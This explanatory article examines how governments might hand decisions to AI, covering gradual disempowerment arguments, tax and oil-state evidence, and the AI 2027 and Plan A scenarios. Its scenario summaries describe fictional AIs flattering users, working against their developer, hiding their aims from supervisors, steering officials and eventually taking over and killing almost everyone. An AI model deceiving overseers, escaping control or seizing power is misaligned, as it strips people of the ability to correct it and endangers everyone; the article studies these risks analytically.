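# Scenarios of AI-run states: how governments might hand decisions to AI, and what the adoption record shows

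## What an AI-run state would be, and who writes about it

An AI-run state is one where AI systems in effect make most administrative and policy decisions, whoever formally holds office. Voters could still elect a parliament, ministers could sign orders and judges could hear cases, but software would produce most of the substance of laws, budgets, permits and benefit awards. No country works this way today. The idea comes from a small body of writing on the risks of AI. Many of the writers worry less about AI seizing power than about officials handing it over gradually because each use of AI is helpful.

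Whether a state is AI-run depends on who settles the questions that the law leaves open, and across how much of the state's business. Governments have used software for decades without becoming AI-run. A tax office computer that multiplies an income by a rate carries out a choice that the legislature made and can read and change. A country that let AI settle every parking fine and nothing else would not be AI-run either. "Most decisions" is hard to count, since one decision on going to war outweighs a million fines. It makes more sense to ask how far a state has gone, and in which offices, than whether it qualifies.

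### Rules, language models, agents and superintelligence

Automated decision-making means using software to make or largely determine official decisions, and the software need not be AI. Much of it follows fixed rules, such as refusing a claim if the applicant's savings exceed the limit. Such a system can do great harm when the rule is wrong, but a programmer can point to the line of code that produced the refusal.

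According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), developers make a language model by training a very large artificial neural network to predict text, using roughly an internet's worth of it, and then training it further to respond to instructions. They can write down principles for the model to follow and train it towards them, but they can't inspect the model to confirm that the training worked, so they have to infer this from its behaviour. A government could use such a model to deal with a letter in which a claimant explains a messy situation that no list of rules foresaw, but nobody could tell by inspecting the model how it would treat the next letter.

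An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts through other software. In a benefits office, it might read a claim, query the tax database, write to the employer and schedule the payment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that current usage differs from the historical meaning of "agent", and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, which Kasirzadeh (2024) defines in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as AI with abilities comparable to human intelligence. An AI-run state requires neither, because a fairly ordinary system would be enough if every ministry relied on it and few officials checked its work.

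### Five levels of delegation

"The government uses AI" can describe a search tool or a system that stops someone's housing benefit. A scale helps distinguish such uses. Suppose a cleaner claims housing benefit, and the office must decide whether a one-off payment from her employer counts as income. If it does, she gets no benefit.

1. AI informs. The system gathers her payslips and the relevant regulations. A caseworker reads them and decides.
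2. AI drafts. The caseworker decides that the payment counts, and the system writes the refusal letter, which the caseworker corrects and sends.
3. AI recommends and a human signs. The system proposes a refusal and gives reasons. The refusal takes effect only if the caseworker signs it.
4. AI decides and a human can overturn. The refusal goes straight to the cleaner. She can ask for an official to look at it, and that official can reverse it.
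5. AI decides without routine review. The refusal stands, and no official looks at the case unless something unusual, such as a lawsuit, forces the office to.

The scale was devised for this reference, but it resembles many older ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely through the levels of driving automation on which regulation of self-driving cars is now based. The most similar scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), defines five levels by the user's role, which moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The approver steps in only when the agent fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission, while the observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. Those categories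 fit one person working with one agent. An official decision also affects a citizen, and the law names the person responsible for it, so the levels here are based on how decisions are signed and reversed.

Levels apply to types of decision, not to whole countries. Fixed-rule software can also be at level 5, and a lot of software that does harmless arithmetic already is. The level for a type of decision can also change gradually without a vote. *AI 2027* predicts in its footnotes that people will at first refuse to let AI agents buy things without their approval, then let small purchases through automatically as the agents prove reliable. A benefits office could similarly let AI approve small awards automatically, then larger ones.

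### The minister who signs what an AI wrote

Level 3 is the hardest to judge from outside. Suppose a transport minister has half an hour to review a forty-page regulation on lorry safety. An AI system wrote the regulation, a two-page summary and a note stating that the regulation complies with existing law. The minister reads the summary, asks one question and signs.

Formal authority, the legal right to decide, is entirely hers. Effective authority, the actual influence over what is decided, lies mostly with whatever produced the draft. The distinction comes from the economics of organisations. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who can always overrule her subordinate and asked when she would bother. With probability E she masters the file herself and picks her favourite option, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on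 the subordinate, who has found a proposal with probability e. The subordinate's favourite is worth only a fraction α of B to her, because the two of them do not want quite the same things. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of the time she spends learning. If she knows nothing and rejects the proposal, she gets nothing, since a blind choice of her own could be a disaster. So an uninformed superior approves whenever α is above zero. Rubber-stamping here is a sensible response to a full desk.

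An AI drafter could take the subordinate's place. If the minister masters one file in twenty and the drafter always has a proposal ready, its proposals settle 95% of her decisions, although she could legally overrule every one. She may be content with this, because with α at 0.9 she gets about 90% of what she would have got by mastering every file, and she saves nearly all the time that would have taken.

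Under the formula, a little extra checking is worth B·(1 − e·α) to the minister, before subtracting the value of her time. That benefit shrinks as the drafter improves. With α at 0.9, it is 0.55B if the drafter finds a proposal half the time, and 0.1B if it always finds one. A capable and mostly faithful drafter therefore gives a rational minister good reason to stop checking, and if α later falls, she will have trouble noticing.

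Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, who want promotion and dislike effort. But α can fall below one even for an AI system that wants nothing, if it was trained toward a slightly different target from the minister's. The gap between formal and effective authority isn't new either. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive's decisions, and civil servants drafted for ministers long before computers did. The change would be that effective authority no longer belonged to an official whom a court can summon and a minister can sack. The minister could still reject a draft she distrusted, at least as long as her ministry employed people able to write another.

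### Where the idea comes from

Worries about rule by machines go back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, but the slow, bureaucratic version is much more recent. *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which AI becomes very good at hitting targets that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but increasingly fails to deliver what they actually want, such as less crime. Christiano wrote that as bureaucracies and armies automate, leaders may one day find that their "nominal authority" gives them no control over what these institutions do.

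In 2021, Andrew Critch told a similar story about business in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which introduced the "production web", a closed loop of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from companies outside the loop. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier version, the "ascended economy". Critch and Russell (2023) retold the story in *TASRA*. In their version, competition drives automation because firms that insist on human workers cannot match the prices of those that automate, and no single person or company is to blame for the result.

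Kasirzadeh then added the slow route to the theory of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Her "decisive" hypothesis describes the familiar sudden catastrophe. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The name now used for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). The paper argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them, and that AI could remove that need. It also describes an AI-run state in which politicians stay in office but turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law already is.

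*AI 2027*, published that April, gave a dated timeline for a much faster scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research and governments come to rely on the results. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind it, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back until 2040. According to the author list in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, four of its six authors had also worked on *AI 2027*.

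### Four kinds of text that readers confuse

These works make different kinds of claim, and evidence that would sink one may leave another untouched.

*Gradual Disempowerment* identifies pressures, describes which way they push, and reasons about what would follow if nothing stopped them. Its only claim about timing is that decision-makers will "soon" feel the pressure, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. Evidence that the pressures are weak, or that something reliably counteracts them, would count against it. Jedlička (2026) raises a serious objection of this kind in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both describe feedback loops that only make matters worse and societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička also calls the accounts "forecasts" and finds them unlikely to come true as described, but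 this objection is weaker because the accounts mostly describe tendencies.

A dated scenario, such as *AI 2027*, describes one path through the future in detail. *AI 2027* states that it aims for predictive accuracy, and also that it depicts one of many possible futures. These statements are compatible because each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely, even if each is a good guess. Ten independent guesses that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's episode 50 (2026) that they had to fill in many specifics they knew to be unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that their fictional AIs adopt. A scenario is useful if the broad order of events and the causes hold up, and a single right or wrong detail is weak evidence of whether they do.

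The title has also caused confusion. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the year they considered most likely for AGI, and a person can hold that view while thinking AGI will probably come later. Their medians, the dates by which each of them saw even odds of AGI, ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the footnotes. They explained the difference in a footnote from the start, and in November 2025 they moved the explanation to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings".

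Those medians are probability forecasts. Each attaches a number to an event that someone can later check, but does not explain how the event would come about. A single miss does not discredit a forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. It is fairer to judge forecasters by their record over many questions.

*Plan A* is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project says it describes what "should happen, not what will happen", though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. The 2040 in its title is the group's target date, which depends on government intervention. Without that intervention, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the same scenario, so quoting 2040 as the group's forecast is wrong by a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly called the plan a prescription, but described *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes", although one of its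 two endings is meant to be hopeful. A person can also recommend a much slower timeline than the one they forecast. In an August 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo presented *Plan A* as a proposal for slower development, and gave the end of 2028 as a median date for the full automation of AI research.

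## How a state could stop depending on its citizens

Every government depends on people to pay taxes on their wages, process claims, carry out its orders as soldiers and police, and mostly obey the law without constant policing. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could end this dependence. Their concern would apply even if the AI systems made competent decisions, because it is about whom those decisions serve.

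### The argument, premise by premise

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the paper, distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Implicit alignment does not depend on officials being kind. Suppose a training course costs the government $10,000 and raises a worker's lifetime pay by $40,000. At a tax rate of 35%, the treasury gets back $14,000, so even a finance minister with no interest in the worker's welfare would fund the course. If competition from AI halves the pay rise, the treasury gets back only $7,000 and loses money. The course still raises the worker's pay by $20,000, twice what it costs, but the minister now needs another reason to fund it.

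The argument also assumes that AI can replace people in these roles, which is a stronger claim than that AI can help them. If clerks at a benefits office use AI to handle twice as many claims, the office still stops working when they walk out, and it depends more on each clerk than it did before. The argument further assumes that governments will choose to replace people, either to save money or because rival states are doing it.

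The last premise is that when a state needs its people less, it loses much of the pressure to serve them, and votes do not replace that pressure. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken explicit controls such as voting as well. A vote only matters if the losers leave office and officials carry out the winners' programme. A government that cancelled an election today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If AI removed those risks, only law and habit would protect elections, and people disagree about how well they would do so.

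### Taxes, force and law

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a state could stop depending on its citizens for tax revenue, security and the running of its legal system. Tax is the simplest case. As AI takes over paid work, taxes on wages bring in less and taxes on AI companies' profits bring in more, so a government protects its income by looking after those companies.

Governments have also depended on their people to staff armies and police forces. During the Boer War, the British army had to turn away many volunteers as unfit. An official committee investigated the nation's physical condition, and in 1906 Parliament let local authorities provide school meals. Needing healthy recruits gave politicians a reason to feed poor children, which they would lose if drones replaced soldiers. A government with automated surveillance and policing would also need less cooperation from the public to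 keep order, so a mass protest would threaten it less, whether or not its officers would refuse to break the protest up.

The legal route is slower. Laws protect people who can find out what the laws are and get someone to enforce them. If AI systems write, interpret and apply the law, complex law becomes easier for the state to manage, and rules could multiply until an ordinary person needs an AI system to learn what she is entitled to. Courts would also need fewer lawyers, judges and perhaps jurors, who can now object when a law produces an absurd result. This is the least certain of the routes, since the same technology could explain a tenancy agreement to someone who can't afford a solicitor. The effect on citizens depends a good deal on whether they get legal AI as capable as the state's.

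### Living well without steering

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and healthier than they are now, with public services that work, but they have little say in what the state does, even though elections might well continue. Their position is like that of a prosperous foreign resident who can't vote, except that they have no other country where they have a say.

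In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. The economy and the state might put land and energy to other uses, or restrict people through rules that nobody can successfully contest. Losing influence can lead to this outcome, because people with little influence have few means of defending what they have. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, gave 80,000 Hours an extreme example. The resources that support one person might instead be used to simulate perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings, and spending those resources on a "legacy human" might eventually seem irresponsible. This example assumes a society that values the welfare of simulated minds, so it is far more speculative than the point about taxes.

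### Why redistribution might not fix it

If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI companies and send everyone a monthly payment. This replaces the lost income but shifts the burden of supporting people onto the state. Kulveit and colleagues use this example to show why they don't expect the economy, the state and culture to correct one another. A worker who used to have an employer who needed her and a government that needed her taxes now relies only on the government, which needs her less than before.

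If a basic income is people's only income, Duvenaud expects many citizens to end up as something like full-time activists. He told 80,000 Hours that the way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more money.

Culture is the other thing that could correct this, since an angry public can change both business and politics. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that economic power shapes cultural narratives as well as political decisions. Companies that earned most of the money could pay for most of the messages that shape public opinion, and a government that depended on their taxes would be reluctant to restrain them. They conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

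Some corrections might still work. A government could write the payment into its constitution, or give citizens shares in AI companies so that they draw dividends instead of grants. Both would be easier to arrange while the government still needs its citizens' work.

### How much revenue rests on wages

The size of the shift can be estimated from tax data. Across the OECD's 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies, personal income tax brought in an average of 23.7% of tax revenue in 2023, social security contributions 25.5% and corporate income tax 11.9%, according to *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Separate payroll taxes raised 0.5% of GDP, about 1.5% of revenue.

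Not all personal income tax comes from wages, because people also pay it on pensions, dividends and business income. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) split it by source for the first time, using data from 29 countries. Tax on employees' pay came to 6.0% of GDP, out of 8.6% for all personal income tax in those countries, or about 70%. If that proportion holds across the whole membership, the share of tax revenue that rests on wages is

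0.70 × 23.7% + 25.5% + 1.5% ≈ 44%.

This is a rough figure. It counts all social security contributions as wage taxes, although the self-employed pay some of them, and the averages give Estonia as much weight as the United States.

If labour income and the taxes on it fell by half, and the government taxed AI profits enough to keep total revenue unchanged, wages would supply about 22% of revenue. Taxes on profits would have to grow nearly threefold, from 12% of revenue to about 34%. Governments would then raise about 50% more from profits than from wages, whereas they now raise more than three and a half times as much from wages as from company profits.

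The 22% holds if half of all pay disappears because some people lose their jobs while the rest earn what they did before. If everyone's pay halved, many people would drop into lower tax bands and the share would be smaller. Value added tax supplies a further 20.5% of revenue. People living on a state payment would still pay it when they bought things, but the treasury would be collecting money it had just handed out. Revenue that citizens generate independently of the state would therefore fall by more than the loss of taxes on pay.

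So far, tax data show no such shift. Average tax revenue reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, according to provisional OECD data, and personal income tax rose relative to GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with figures. An OECD summary (2025) attributes that rise to governments raising effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures. The longer trend is mixed. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of personal income tax that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries the OECD examined, but the amount collected from pay grew relative to GDP in 18 of them. These data predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so they show where governments start from but give little indication of how AI will affect them.

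Chile suggests that the wage share alone doesn't decide how a state behaves. Personal income tax and social security contributions together made up less than 15% of its tax revenue in 2023, according to OECD data. That is below the 22% in the example, yet Chile holds competitive elections. Chilean firms and ministries still need Chileans to work, and value added tax, which brings in 41.6% of revenue, falls on shoppers who mostly earned the money they spend. The wage share is a useful warning sign, but a government can depend on people's work without taxing their wages much.

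### What oil states show

A rentier state funds itself mainly from income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as a precedent. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether oil money makes governments less democratic.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to have more authoritarian governments, even after he adjusted for differences such as income. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities. Ross tested three possible explanations and found some support for each. Oil money might let a government keep taxes low and buy off discontent, it might pay for stronger internal security forces, or it might produce growth without the social changes that tend to bring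 democracy. The first two closely resemble the tax and security routes in the argument about AI.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), thought that such comparisons could mislead. Countries differ in ways that no dataset captures, and dictatorship may lead to oil dependence rather than the reverse, because a badly run dictatorship may fail to develop other industries. They therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to test whether a country became more authoritarian as it relied more on resources. They found no such link, and in many of their tests, resources even appeared to help democracy.

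Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data and models. They accepted that the critics might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found that oil wealth clearly hindered transitions to democracy from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments in developing countries gained control of it in the 1970s. Splitting a dataset after a null result can produce a spurious finding, but this change in control was a good historical reason to split the data there.

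Oil money seems to help existing autocracies last, provided that the government controls the money. This is a narrower claim than that oil kills democracy, and it is weak evidence about what would happen to a rich democracy that found a new source of income. Norway struck oil in 1969, long after it had become a democracy, and remains one. It also never stopped taxing its people. In 2023 corporate tax made up 28.8% of Norwegian tax revenue, more than twice the OECD average, but personal income tax and social security contributions together still made up 45%.

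Comparing AI to oil could understate or overstate the danger. Oil replaces only a government's need for its citizens' money, and even the richest oil state has to find clerks and soldiers, often abroad. AI might replace those workers too, which would make the danger greater than the record of oil states suggests. But a government can seize the oil under its own territory, while AI profits may go to companies on another continent. A government that loses its wage taxes and cannot reach those profits will be short of money and will probably need its citizens' cooperation more than ever.

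### Would aligned AI warn people?

On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one critic of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues considered a case where developers can make each AI system do what its user wants at little extra cost. The critic doubted that the slow loss of control could then happen at all, because people would ask their AI systems where a new way of running the government was likely to lead, and would choose something else if the answer was that humans would lose control. The critic thought this would hold even if people did not cooperate, since ministers, shareholders and board members all want to keep their own power, and each would have a very capable AI adviser to help. Another commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning office by promising to end an arrangement under which voters starved.

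One author conceded that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. He thought it depended on how hard it is for people to coordinate, because if it is too hard they could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Another replied that AI is mostly built and deployed by organisations rather than individuals, and an AI system that faithfully follows a ministry's instructions serves the public only as well as the ministry does. The institution can drift even if every system does as it is told. In an example from the thread, a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use, and factions compete to edit the principles it follows. The AI ends up with muddled directives and a focus on the growth of one power structure, which leaves everyone else permanently marginalised.

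Another participant described how this could happen in an ordinary bureaucracy. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US rules held up testing. Even with an AI system that gave every official the help they asked for, testing might well have stayed illegal if half had asked how to permit tests and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment.

The two sides also disagreed about speed. A defender of the paper argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for humans to think will lose to its rivals. The critic answered that an AI system that truly represents someone can decide for them at full speed.

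The critic seems right that it is hard to see how every powerful person could lose power while getting good advice. But he also worried that some people could use AI to gain far more power than others. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) similarly argues that an aligned artificial general intelligence would pursue the goals of whoever controls it, including thoughtless or malicious goals, and that such control would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree. A president with perfectly obedient AI clerks and soldiers would not need the public either. So although alignment is a good answer to the claim that all humans will lose control, it is a poor answer to the claim that states will stop depending on most of their citizens.

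### The premises that matter most

Nearly everyone would agree that governments need taxes, staff and soldiers, and that this need has sometimes made them treat people better. The argument depends far more on whether AI replaces people or only assists them, and on whether votes can protect people the state no longer needs.

Most citizens lose their leverage once the state can do without them, even if it still needs some workers. If a country's power grid still requires five hundred technicians, those technicians can bargain hard, but mainly for themselves. However, if AI keeps creating work that only people can do, and that work is spread widely, the state still needs most citizens and the argument fails, whatever happens to elections.

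Pensioners are the best evidence against what Kulveit and colleagues say about votes. Retired people pay little tax on wages, staff no ministries and fight in no armies, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, in large part because they vote. A defender of the paper could reply that the state still needs workers, who love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet held elections in which the economy could do without nearly all the voters. Oil states provide little evidence, because the autocracies among them mostly had no free elections to lose.

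## What the dated scenarios say governments will hand over

The argument about taxes, soldiers and votes gives no dates, but other writers have described, sometimes month by month, which decisions officials would hand to AI and why. *AI 2027*, the most detailed of these scenarios, has two endings that branch from the same story in October 2027. Governments hand over a great deal in both, including the one meant to be hopeful. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same group, also ends in a handover, but recommends it, and only after a decade of preparation.

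### Up to the vote of October 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of its research. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The US government adopts the models slowly at first. In late 2026 the Department of Defense gives OpenBrain more contracts for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules delay the work. In February 2027 a staffer still drafts the memo on whether to nationalise the company, and the President follows the advice of technology executives. As late as August he wonders whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks.

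The company delegates sooner than the government does. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers increasingly ask Agent-3 from June 2027 how to divide up resources and handle the government. They hesitate at first, but less as its short-term advice keeps working out. Agent-3 also flatters its users, which makes it less helpful on decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate. Much of the important work of government involves such decisions. A minister might come to trust a model because its forecasts of hospital admissions, which she can check within a month, prove right. She could then end up taking its advice on a pension reform, which she may not be able to judge for ten years.

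In September researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House expands OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

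Neither vote hands a government decision to an AI. The vote to carry on leaves Agent-4 running much of OpenBrain's research at about level 4, where the AI decides and people can overrule it. This matters to the state because Agent-4 later designs the model that officials will consult.

### The race ending

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027 and soon gives it more autonomy over power plants, data centres, new products, lobbying and military research. The committee is delighted to approve this. Its members decided weeks earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. Throughout this ending, the AI hides its real aims from the people who supervise it.

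By December cabinet-level officials, the most powerful members of Congress and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours every day. Formally this is level 1, because the officials ask questions and then decide for themselves, and no law gives the AI authority over anything. But within a few months they depend on it so much that the thought of losing access feels like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend at the same time. A few refuse to use it, and rivals who do outcompete them. In the story, December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

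By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but "authorities almost always accept its recommendations". This is formally level 3 but in practice closer to level 5, because the monitoring no longer works and the authorities rarely refuse. The quoted sentence comes from a passage about OpenBrain's computers and does not specify which authorities it means, so it does not clearly predict what ministries will do.

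Little of the text is about government itself. Copies of Agent-5 manage the economic transition so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs to AI, and the politicians they advise are unusually generous to the unemployed. Level 4 fits best, because managing a transition takes thousands of decisions that nobody could approve one at a time, but the story is vague about the arrangements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, moves faster than ever but remains a bottleneck, still "excruciatingly slow" compared with the flow of new drugs.

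The largest handovers of 2028 are military and industrial. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. AI systems in Beijing make the same case to Chinese commanders. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives red tape and AI acts as central planner, using phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct workers in every detail of building a factory. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. This is level 5, and unlike the advice to cabinet members, it requires an official act to suspend the usual rules.

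In 2029 leaders keep their titles and go on "leading", which the text calls a charade, while most other people live on a luxurious basic income. Leaders still have formal authority in 2030, when the robot economy runs out of room and the AI easily obtains permission to expand into areas where people live. A few months later it kills almost everyone. The AI-run state therefore lasts about two years in this ending.

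### The hopeful ending delegates too

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of models, starting with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can follow more easily. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to move most of the trailing companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the President, then control the models. Each can read the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest.

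For a while people keep effective authority as well. In February 2028 the President and OpenBrain's chief executive ask Safer-3 how to proceed, and it sets out three options: do nothing and let China overtake, race hard, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses to race. This is a strong form of level 1. By that point copies of the model keep full reports ready on the hundred questions they predict he will ask, and can answer any other question a hundred times faster than his best human analysts. He could still ask the analysts, but he would have to choose to do so despite the delay.

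He has less influence by the summer. At a summit in June, some American delegates wear earpieces that relay the AI's advice, and the Chinese delegates carry custom laptops. The AI systems steer the negotiations on both sides. In July the two systems agree on the terms of a treaty between themselves and report them to their governments, which both accept. The treaty is at level 3 because the governments could have refused it.

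By October, copies of Safer-4 are managing the economic transition, and AI bureaucrats assist the FDA. The race ending describes the transition in almost identical words, including the politicians' unusual generosity. The AI is loyal in only one of the two endings, but in both the government hands over the same function within a few months of the same date, and citizens see the same good results. If the scenario is right about this, voters could learn little from good public services about whether they could trust the system that ran them.

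Elections continue in this ending. The committee gives both main parties the same access to AI campaign advice, and the Vice President wins in November 2028. When voters ask him who controls the AI, he describes the committee as a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take charge, but the Vice President says Congress would be much too slow. The writers state that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though readers sometimes treat this ending as their advice.

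### Why the officials in the story agree

Fear of China drives the biggest decisions in *AI 2027*, including the committee's vote to carry on and the creation of the economic zones. Competition within Washington spreads the use of the AI's advice, because officials who don't use it lose ground to those who do. By 2029, people also grow more confident in the AI with each week that passes without any sign of treachery, although a disloyal AI that was waiting for its chance would show no sign either.

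These motives are believable, but the group did much less work on them than on the technology. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out the story, and took comments from more than 100 readers. It also published supporting forecasts on computing power, AI timelines, the speed of AI progress, security and the goals that AI systems might develop, but none on how quickly governments adopt software. The dates for new AI abilities extend measured trends, at least up to 2026, whereas the dates for government assume that officials would rely on a brilliant adviser within weeks of getting one. Even if the AI abilities arrive on schedule, officials could take longer to rely on them.

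The writers considered it plausible that AI progress during 2027 would run up to five times slower or faster than in the story, and they have revised their forecasts several times since. At a fifth of the speed, that year's gains would take until the end of 2031, giving officials years to write rules about who may consult the AI and on what. But some steps hardly depend on speed. A cabinet could come to rely on a good AI adviser as easily over five years as over five weeks, and perhaps more easily, because by then few of its staff would remember working without one.

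The economic zones are less plausible on the dates given. Governments would have to suspend rules that local authorities, unions and neighbours care about. An arms race might persuade politicians to try this, but opponents could still sue, and in the scenario no court blocks or delays the zones.

### *Plan A*: a handover on purpose

*AI 2027* has a vice president who tells voters that their legislature is too slow. *Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a government that gets more time. The group recommends this plan but does not expect it to happen. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the writers put the chance of *Plan A* or something like it at 5–20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow it. Together these figures give about a 4–17% chance that the world takes this route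 and avoids catastrophe.

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner proposes a deal to China. Each country registers its AI chips, moves them to data centres that the other can inspect, and continues to regulate its own companies. Both then raise a shared limit on AI capability until around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. They spend the following years making the systems trustworthy, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

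Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, gives the fullest account of AI inside this government in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he speaks only for himself. He explains that the writers had America make only good choices but required other countries to behave believably. China agrees because it shares America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie suits it. *Plan A* therefore shows what might follow if American officials agreed, without trying to show that they would.

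Governments in the scenario use AI in several ways before 2040. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the most capable models do and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. This is level 1, and inspectors could not do the job alone because there is too much to read. Voters, politicians and journalists also consult AI forecasters about which policies would work. Alexander calls these forecasters the writers' "excuse" for supposing that a sluggish political system finds the will to act. When a minister follows their policy recommendations, the forecasters are at about level 3. Their value depends largely on whether people have good reason to believe them. In 2033 companies come under pressure to train "truthseeking" AI, but lie detectors for AI become reliable only in 2037.

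In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules in special economic zones so that AI can build quickly. *Plan A* also uses these zones, but governments confine fast, AI-assisted industry to them so that all the countries in the deal can monitor it.

Meanwhile, AI takes most of the work. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a dividend from the proceeds. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed". His answer is to prevent a monopoly by having several companies in several countries reach the same level and publish their research, so that no single firm or president commands all the AI workers. This gives citizens less protection against a government that can choose among many suppliers and still doesn't need its people than against a ruler who controls all the AI workers.

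The deliberate handover comes in about 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AI systems are aligned. Alexander distinguishes a "policy layer" of government, which people keep, from a "sovereignty layer", which they give up. A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and would refuse if someone attempting a coup ordered a launch for no reason.

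This reverses the usual order of delegation. Most governments would automate parking fines long before weapons, but here the gravest decision passes fully to AI while people still make the ordinary ones. The arrangement also fits the five levels awkwardly, because a person decides and an AI can overturn the decision. Level 5 is the closest match, since nobody can overrule the AI's refusal. Alexander's reason for the arrangement is that by 2040 the remaining dangers, such as war and cheating on the deal, would come from misaligned humans.

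His argument is good if the AI is as trustworthy as the scenario supposes. If it isn't, the handover removes the means of correcting the mistake. One principle of *Plan A* is that progress should be reversible. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. An AI designed to resist an illegitimate order from a president might also resist a legitimate order to give back control, unless someone had found a reliable way for it to tell the two apart.

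Some of the strongest doubts come from sympathisers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of the responses, reports that Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the drafts, would prefer a slower handover. Mowshowitz agrees and says the writers would too. Alexander likewise thinks that waiting until 2100 for superintelligence would be fine if the AI systems advised it, and that the scenario moves quickly after 2040 only for the sake of the story. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people and AI working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He values the plan mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

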